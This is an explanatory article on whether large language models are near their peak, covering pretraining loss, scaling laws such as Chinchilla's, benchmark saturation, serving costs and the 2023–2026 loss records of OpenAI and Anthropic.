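# How far large language models are from their peak, and how fast their quality and serving cost were expected to improve

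## What does it mean for a language model to be far from its peak?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Companies use this ability in products that answer questions, write software and do office work. The best-known families of models are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since about 2020, many researchers and companies have argued that these models are far from the best they can be, and that their output will keep improving while the cost of producing it falls. Others have expected progress to level off. Part of the disagreement is over what "best" means, because quality has several measures and a model can improve quickly on one without improving on another.

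### Training, use and price

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a very large body of text and code. The model learns arithmetic without anyone programming it in, because the best way to predict what follows "17 + 25 =" is to add. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, describes the result as a compressor, since a good predictor makes it possible to store the same text in fewer bits.

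Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The method works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as Pachocki told Nature in an interview that The Decoder summarised. RL also trains models to make good use of reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working on a problem, before it gives its answer.

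Inference means running the finished model. The model reads the user's text, produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each token takes computation, so providers bill developers by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input. In November 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*, OpenAI's top model on sale, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, cost $2 and $10. At those prices, a request with 5,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, most of them reasoning, costs 84 cents on Astra (4 cents for input and 80 cents for output) and 21 cents on Sol.

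These are prices, which may be well above or below the serving cost. The serving cost is what the provider spends on inference, and outsiders rarely see it.

### Loss and perplexity

Researchers judge pretraining by its loss, also known as log-perplexity: the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

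$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. Raising $e$ to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

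The average depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. The three probabilities above multiply to give the whole passage a probability of 0.1. If another model gave the passage the same probability but cut it into two tokens, its loss per token would be 1.15 and its perplexity 3.16, even though it predicted the text equally well. The average also depends on the training data and the test data. For these reasons, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warned against comparing losses across companies and considered how loss changes within one family of models more informative.

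OpenAI published such a path in November 2026. On its main evaluation data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models have gone below 0.8. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.23. Loss is an average per token, so small differences compound over a passage. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.80, the probability the model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of $e^{11}$, or about 60,000.

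### Three things that "peak" can mean

**The lowest loss a method can reach.** No model can push the loss on real text to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a document records the tosses of a fair coin, even the best possible predictor has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, on every toss. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computation, include a term for this irreducible loss. Mint's *Explained* reported that Pachocki does not expect a loss of 0 and does not know how much inherent randomness OpenAI's test data contain. He also expects that as the loss nears its minimum, it will fall more slowly, but each small reduction will bring a larger leap in ability. A flattening loss curve would then be a poor sign of a plateau in ability, but this is hard to test while nobody knows the size of the irreducible loss.

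**The maximum score on a test.** A benchmark is a standard test for models, and most benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Epoch AI compares models over longer periods using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, with more credit for success on harder ones. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), and the scale has no maximum.

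The index shows how saturation affects a benchmark score. On the curve in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with an ECI of 140 should solve 25% of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and a model with an ECI of 150 should solve 72%. Extending the curve gives about 95% at 160 and 99% at 170. A ten-point rise in ECI therefore adds 47 percentage points to the score in the middle of the range but only about 4 near the top. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see progress stall even if models kept improving.

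A model's peak can mean **the point at which further gains stop being worth their cost**, which depends on the buyer as much as on the model. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A buyer whose work resembles that benchmark has little reason to pay for Astra, though one who would lose a million dollars from a single missed bug may still find it worth the price.

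Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a general argument that this point is far away. In a passage quoted in the essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, he claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of what its developer spends on training and running it, and that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence is super-exponential. If the first premise is right, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor, say ten. If the second is also right, the value eventually grows by more than that factor at each step, so more spending keeps paying for itself. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, but *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that both premises assume intelligence comes in equal steps along one line, which in its view nobody has shown.

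OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, 2026, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. So these customers had not, on the whole, decided that the older and cheaper models were good enough. The figures are limited evidence, because they come from the seller and count requests rather than measure what customers gained.

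### At one peak and far from another

Four OpenAI models show how far apart the measures can drift. Kaplan set their pretraining losses beside their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
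| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while the loss hardly moved. The gain came from RL and the use of reasoning tokens, which pretraining loss does not measure, so an observer who saw only the loss might have concluded that OpenAI had reached its limit. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but scored well below o3. Epoch AI's own scores agree closely, at 137 for GPT-4.5 and 147 for o3. Their 90% ranges do not overlap, so benchmark noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

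A benchmark can also saturate long before loss stops falling. According to OpenAI, the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around GPT-4. GPT-4 scored near full marks on them with a loss of 0.91, and later models reduced that loss by more than a tenth. Whether pretraining itself stalled in between is a separate dispute.

### Why quality needs a price beside it

The guide *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a benchmark score as a function of four inputs: the model, its settings, the software around it and the scoring method. One setting is the thinking budget, the amount of reasoning the model may write before it answers. A larger budget often raises the score without changing the model's parameters, but the user pays for every extra token.

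Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a model solves a certain problem half the time and its attempts are independent. It scores 50% with one try. If it gets five tries and needs only one success, it scores 97%, at up to five times the cost. If all five must succeed, it scores 3%. The model's quality therefore has no single measure, though specifying a budget, such as a dollar per task, comes much closer to giving it one.

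A benchmark score alone doesn't show how much a model costs to run, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates. OpenAI reported that Astra had a modest lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, but cost only about 5% as much per task. The comparison is flawed because, as IBTimes UK noted, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The nine missing tasks could change the lead in points, but they could hardly explain a twentyfold difference in cost.

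Falling cost can therefore mean two things. The price at fixed quality is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test. The frontier price is the price of running the best model available at the time. The two can change at very different rates. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its successor in November cost $8 and $40, so OpenAI's frontier price per token fell by 20%. At the November launch, OpenAI said that the new Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost. By that measure, the price of September's quality had fallen by about 85% in little over two months. One company's test of its own products is weak evidence for such a steep fall, and broader price records are a better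 guide.

Sol's rates are one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for both input and output, but its cost on the tasks was one-seventh of Astra's, so it must also have used fewer tokens, roughly 30% fewer if the mix of input and output was similar. Higher token use can also outweigh a lower price. A model that charges half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens costs 50% more. Cost per completed task accounts for token use as well as listed prices.

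### The claim and the opposing view

The claim about quality is that much better output is still to come. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear as OpenAI's loss enters the range from 0.68 to 0.70, though the company does not know which ones. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls pretraining boring but expects the large companies to keep investing in it.

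The claim about cost is that a given quality of output will keep getting cheaper to produce. OpenAI describes its own progress this way, reporting that the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

People who thought a plateau was near argued that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller returns, and that RL was adding skills one at a time without producing a general ability to learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the second argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that companies were paying for special training in web browsers and Excel, and that a system able to learn on the job as people do would not need this training. Patel called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term".

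## What do scaling laws say about how much improvement is left?

Diminishing returns from larger pretraining runs are part of the scaling laws themselves. Researchers obtain these formulas by training many small models, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending the curve to larger models. The two best-known papers, from 2020 and 2022, both found that loss falls smoothly as models and data grow, but they recommended different ways to divide a budget between model size and data.

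### Two laws and a disagreement

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, on up to 23 billion tokens of text. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. Loss followed a power law, so each doubling of model size cut it by about 5%. Ten times the computation, allocated well, cut it by about 11%. The fitted curves fall toward zero loss. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten before then, but saw no sign of flattening in their data.

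"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers then built larger models, such as DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters, while keeping the training text at around 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports results from more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concludes that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much computation as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

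Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which makes a model's adjustments smaller as a training run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so their method made short runs look worse than they were. They also used smaller models and left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) largely resolved the difference between the two laws by counting these parameters. According to DeepTech's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese report on a review by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, the earlier advice then looks like an approximation that holds only for small models.

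### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}.$$

The paper prints the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28, but comments in its source files give more digits, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chinchilla Scaling*.

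$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by limited size, since even a perfectly trained model with $N$ parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added by limited training, since the model has learned from only $D$ tokens.

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, so its data penalty is 0.22 while its size penalty is only 0.05. Its predicted loss is 1.97. Chinchilla has a data penalty of 0.142 and a size penalty of 0.085, which gives a lower predicted loss of 1.92.

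Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so ten times both takes about 100 times the computation:

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative computation | Predicted loss | Part above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.92 | 0.227 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.113 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.056 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation halves the part of the loss above $E$ and cuts the total loss by 0.115, or 6%. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, that multiplies the probability that the model gives the correct text by nearly 100,000. The second hundredfold increase requires a hundred times as much extra computation as the first and brings half the gain, so each unit of improvement requires about 200 times as much computation.

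The philosopher Toby Ord considers these returns poor. According to the summary in the post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, he argues that progress will stall fairly quickly unless the next models speed up AI research or developers find a new way to scale. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, accepts the diminishing returns but treats the computation in the law as an abstract quantity. Its practical cost can fall as hardware and methods improve, so progress can continue even as each gain requires more computation.

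How much this matters depends on how fast computation grows. On the Chinchilla constants, halving the part of the loss above $E$ takes about 90 times the computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year hardware gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, better methods make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective, and the largest developers spend about 3.6 times as much. Together these multiply effective computation by 14 a year, so the largest developers would halve that part of the loss about every 20 months. If their spending stopped growing, a halving would take a little over three years. Either way, each halving lowers the loss by less than the one before, and Ord's pessimism is right if the gains in usefulness shrink too. His exception for new ways to scale is important, though, because RL raised OpenAI's benchmark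 scores while pretraining loss barely moved.

### Why $E$ is a weak guide to a ceiling

The irreducible loss $E$ depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it is not a fixed property of language. Chinchilla had only 0.23 of loss left to remove on its own data. OpenAI's recent models have losses below 0.8, less than half of Chinchilla's $E$, but those losses are measured on the company's own data, which has a different $E$.

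The floor depends on how text is split into tokens, for the same reason the loss does. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that a text's total unpredictability is the same however it is split, if the original can be recovered exactly. Splitting the text into fewer tokens therefore raises the floor per token.

The kind of text also matters. Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte to encode computer code from GitHub but 1.03 for chat logs from an Ubuntu forum. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the fitted floor differs between web pages and hospital discharge summaries. Even for one collection of text, the floor is lower for a model that can use more of the preceding text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, at a rate that depends on the data set.

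Estimates of $E$ vary even when the data and tokens are fixed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the Chinchilla runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. They estimated $E = 1.8172$, with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for the size penalty, and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the data penalty.

The refit raised $E$ by 0.12, with a standard error of 0.03. That is slightly more than the gain from the first hundredfold step in the table. The refit puts Chinchilla 0.157 above the floor instead of 0.227, which removes almost a third of the estimated room for improvement. The estimated benefit of more computation changes less. A hundredfold increase cuts the remaining gap by 56% with the new constants and 50% with the old.

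$E$ is so uncertain because it lies outside the measured range. The colour scale in the figure stopped at a loss of 2.00, above both estimates, and the fit extrapolated from there to infinitely large models and data sets. Small departures from a power law would change the estimate, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature at high computation in the best split between model size and data.

Theory gives another reason for caution, because the size penalty may end at a finite model size, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who attribute the penalty to models storing many concepts in a space with too few dimensions, so that the concepts overlap and cause errors. On their account, these errors vanish once a model's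 width, the number of dimensions it uses for each token, matches the size of its vocabulary. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, a model would need to be about six times as wide as Chinchilla, which had a width of 8,192.

Newer models have come closer to the estimated floor on loss, but where that floor lies is still uncertain. Extrapolating from publicly released models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte for its test text. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. As a check, the paper varies the assumed floor between those two values. Kimi-K2-Base's loss could still fall by 7% if the floor is at the lower value, but not at all if it is at the upper one. If the true floor were 5% below the paper's estimate, the remaining gap would be about two-thirds larger.

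Even if $E$ were known precisely, it would limit only how well a model can predict text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a calculation right, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 90%. The model goes from nearly useless at the task to fairly reliable, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. The gap of 0.113 in the table's second row is about 25 times as large. The formula does not predict which skills a model will gain, and loss is a poor guide to scores on particular tasks. $E$ also does not limit the gains from RL, which pretraining loss does not measure.

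### How a fit goes wrong

In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) describes scaling laws as a tool for dividing computation between model size and data. According to DeepTech, Weng warns that the answer can depend on details that look trivial, including how the data are rounded, the settings of the fitting program, the range of model sizes and what counts as a parameter.

The Chinchilla paper is her main example. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants with a program that stops when further changes bring almost no improvement. They had it average the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped too soon. The resulting constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The paper's two other methods give about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used, and the refit agrees with them.

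The same mistake made the error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a separate error, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical data set of 100 billion tokens.

Weng's review includes a simulation in which readers can change the noise, the rounding and the fitted range and see how the extrapolated curve moves. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal computation, gives biased answers even on artificial data with no noise. For published Llama 3 data from Meta, the bias would make the model too small and waste 6.5% of the training computation, worth about $1.4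 million.

Outsiders often cannot check for such errors. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their fits.

A developer choosing a model's size can tolerate 6.5% waste. The same kinds of error matter more when estimating how much improvement is left, because that estimate is a small difference between a measured loss and an extrapolated minimum loss.

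### When the text runs short

The Chinchilla formula is based on training runs that made less than one full pass over the available text. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the laws guiding modern training assume text is this plentiful. Developers who run short of good text must train on the same text several times, and the formula then needs to be changed.

Consider a developer who has 1.4 trillion tokens and uses each of them once. The data penalty stays at 0.142 whatever the size of the model, so the loss cannot fall below 1.84. Further passes over the text help, but by less each time. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose 2023 work DeepTech summarises, separate the number of unique tokens from the number of repetitions and let the value of a repeated token shrink by a fixed proportion with each pass. In a simple version, $U$ unique tokens used $k$ times are worth

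$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{k-1}) = U\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}$$

tokens of fresh text, where $r$ is the fraction of its value that a token keeps from one pass to the next. With $r = 0.9$, chosen for illustration, ten passes are worth 6.5 passes over fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than ten. The developer's loss would then stay above 1.77 even with an infinitely large model. This floor is higher than $E$, but the developer can lower it by finding or producing more text.

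Repeating training text can also harm a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty to the formula for overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to new text. Past a certain computing budget, more repetition becomes counterproductive, and the paper recommends a larger model instead. It found that strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%. Part of the apparent shortage of text is therefore due to weaknesses in the training method. The paper cautions that its formula may fail beyond the number of repetitions it tested, and Weng notes that researchers have no theory for why either correction takes the form it does.

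### Will cheap models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will let "meek" models, built or run on small budgets, approach the performance of the best models even if the leading developers keep increasing their spending exponentially.

Their model starts with two developers who each spend $1,000, enough for about $10^{20}$ operations. One keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better hardware and methods, and each reaches a loss of

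$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155},$$

where $C$ is effective computation. The big spender pulls ahead at first, and its lead peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By then it has used up most of the available gains, while the small developer still has large ones to come. After ten years the lead is down to about 0.09, although the big spender now pays about $340 million per model.

The disputed value of $E$ does not affect this result, because both developers face the same floor and it cancels out of the difference. The exponent matters much more. With the shallower curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the lead keeps growing for about ten years.

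The assumption of equal access to better methods is doubtful, because leading companies keep many of theirs secret. *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only four months. This gives limited support to Gundlach and colleagues' prediction that the gap in ability will close, because a steady four-month delay would not mean that the gap is shrinking. The essay explains the short delay by the followers' ability to train on the outputs of the leading models. If so, their progress depends on the leaders' progress, and they might fall behind if the leaders cut off access. Many of these followers are also well-funded companies with budgets far above $1,000.

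They also acknowledge assuming that all the models learn to predict the same fixed body of text. A leader can use RL and synthetic data to change what its model learns, and they say they are unsure whether their argument covers such cases. This is a serious gap because much of the recent progress has come from RL.

A small lead in loss can also matter a lot. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, and the steps are independent, the first completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second 13%. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar effect when they modelled tasks that require several correct MMLU answers in a row, where the developer that spent more kept its advantage for longer. They add that small differences can decide contests between rivals.

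Their own data are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the scores of models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved closer to those of the best models overall. But saturation also pushes scores together, so this is weak evidence of equal ability. When they compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training cost, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed steady or growing.

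*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a given training budget, and that developers deliberately train small models on far more text to make them cheap to run. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would use the same training computation as Chinchilla and have a loss only 0.03 higher, or 0.06 with the refitted constants, if the formula holds at such an extreme ratio. It would need about a tenth of the computation to produce each token. Users would get nearly the same text prediction at a much lower serving cost, but the developer would still have to pay for a training run as large as Chinchilla's.

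## Did pretraining stop paying off between 2023 and 2026?

A new model can disappoint the people who paid for it even when its loss falls exactly as a scaling law predicts. In late 2024, researchers at several leading companies told reporters that their newest and largest models had improved less than they had hoped. Loss figures that OpenAI kept private until November 2026 largely confirm those accounts for 2023 to 2025, but also show a steep fall in loss in 2026.

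### The case for a plateau

The reports appeared within days of each other in November 2024, and Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collected several of them. In May, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. According to The Information, employees who tried the finished model found a far smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was better with language but perhaps no better at coding, and it might cost more to run. Three people told Reuters about delays and disappointing results at major labs trying to beat GPT-4. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

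Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had done as much as anyone to spread the idea that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better. He now told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". Obsolete points out that he had an interest in saying so, since his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its competitors. But people inside those companies were describing the same problem.

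A limited supply of training text was a plausible cause. At a conference that December, Sutskever compared training text to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) had already estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated passes, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

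How soon the text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{26}$ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. But companies want models that are small and cheap to run, so they train on more tokens per parameter. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that companies overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla's ratio. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same computation would use about 180 trillion tokens, well over half the stock, so the shortage results partly from developers' efforts to make models cheaper to serve.

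OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer platform that July. GPT-5 followed in August to a cool reception. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that an essay on the path to human-level AI, drafted before the launch, needed no changes afterwards, which "says something about how uneventful GPT-5 is". Many users also complained that GPT-5 misjudged which questions needed longer reasoning.

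Sara Hooker, who had led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training computation and performance had become unreliable. Small recent models often outperformed much larger old ones. This is good evidence that methods and data had improved, but weaker evidence that increasing size had stopped helping, because a larger model built with the new methods might do even better.

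Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, had a more basic objection, that no amount of scaling would take text predictors to human-level intelligence, because they lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well. Loss figures can hardly settle that question, because a model could keep getting better at predicting text and still lack what LeCun thinks is missing.

### OpenAI's record

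OpenAI tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, explains why OpenAI had used similar code to judge GPT-4.5. Public benchmark questions end up in training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. OpenAI's private code is not on the web, and OpenAI kept the test portion out of training.

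The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, then barely changed for almost three years, except for GPT-4.5, at 0.876. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, still had a loss close to GPT-4's, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and was below 0.8 by November.

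*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second by about 0.156, about seven times as fast. The lines meet in February 2026. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

The factor of seven depends on the period the first trend line covers. Its slope of 0.022 a year implies that the loss fell by about 0.07 over the roughly three years from ChatGPT's launch to February 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by about 0.08. So the line averages one early drop with a long, nearly flat stretch. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.008 in two years, or 0.004 a year, and the 2026 pace was about 40 times as fast as that. But the 2026 pace was not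 unusual compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That step took between four months and a year, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 one starts from, so the loss fell at a rate of between 0.08 and 0.27 a year. The record fits a resumption of pretraining progress at least as well as it fits a sevenfold speedup.

GPT-4.5 shows how much a larger pretraining run could help during the flat stretch. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put its pretraining computation at roughly ten times that of GPT-4. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues used, ten times the computation removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was above the floor. GPT-4.5 should therefore have removed at least 0.045, but it removed about 0.034. The comparison is rough because the curve's exponent comes from other text. Still,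 it suggests that GPT-4.5 improved somewhat less than the scaling law predicts, but not by enough to show that the law had failed. Its gain was also less than half of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which fits what the employees told The Information.

GPT-5 is much weaker evidence about scale. OpenAI's models of that period predicted text about as well as GPT-4 had, so the users GPT-5 disappointed were not judging a bigger pretraining run.

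### Anthropic's record

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, 2026. It shows loss falling over time, from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Only its shape can be compared with that of OpenAI's curve, for the reasons given earlier. Microsoft's AI chief makes the same point about companies' loss scores in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

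Anthropic's models also went through a period of flat loss, though the published comparison covers a shorter period. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost the same loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A company can improve a product several times without a better pretrained model, so eight months of flat loss does not show that Anthropic tried to train one and failed.

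Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less. That limit is about 170 times the computation used to train Chinchilla. Enormous training runs therefore probably don't account for most of the year's new Claude models, but the exceptions may include the largest and most capable ones. The figure counts raw operations, so it doesn't reflect methods or data that make each operation more useful.

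### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who was pessimistic about scaling, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

A small test set makes each loss figure less certain. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the figures by similar amounts and leave the differences between them fairly accurate. Chance might explain a gap of 0.002 between two models, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.1 over several successive releases.

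The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, is a more serious concern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, which by itself raises the loss per token. If it used 3% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006.

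An uncorrected change would therefore make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it would not create the bend, which came almost two years later. A second change in early 2026, to a tokenizer that cuts code into smaller pieces, could create the bend, but none of the published accounts mentions one.

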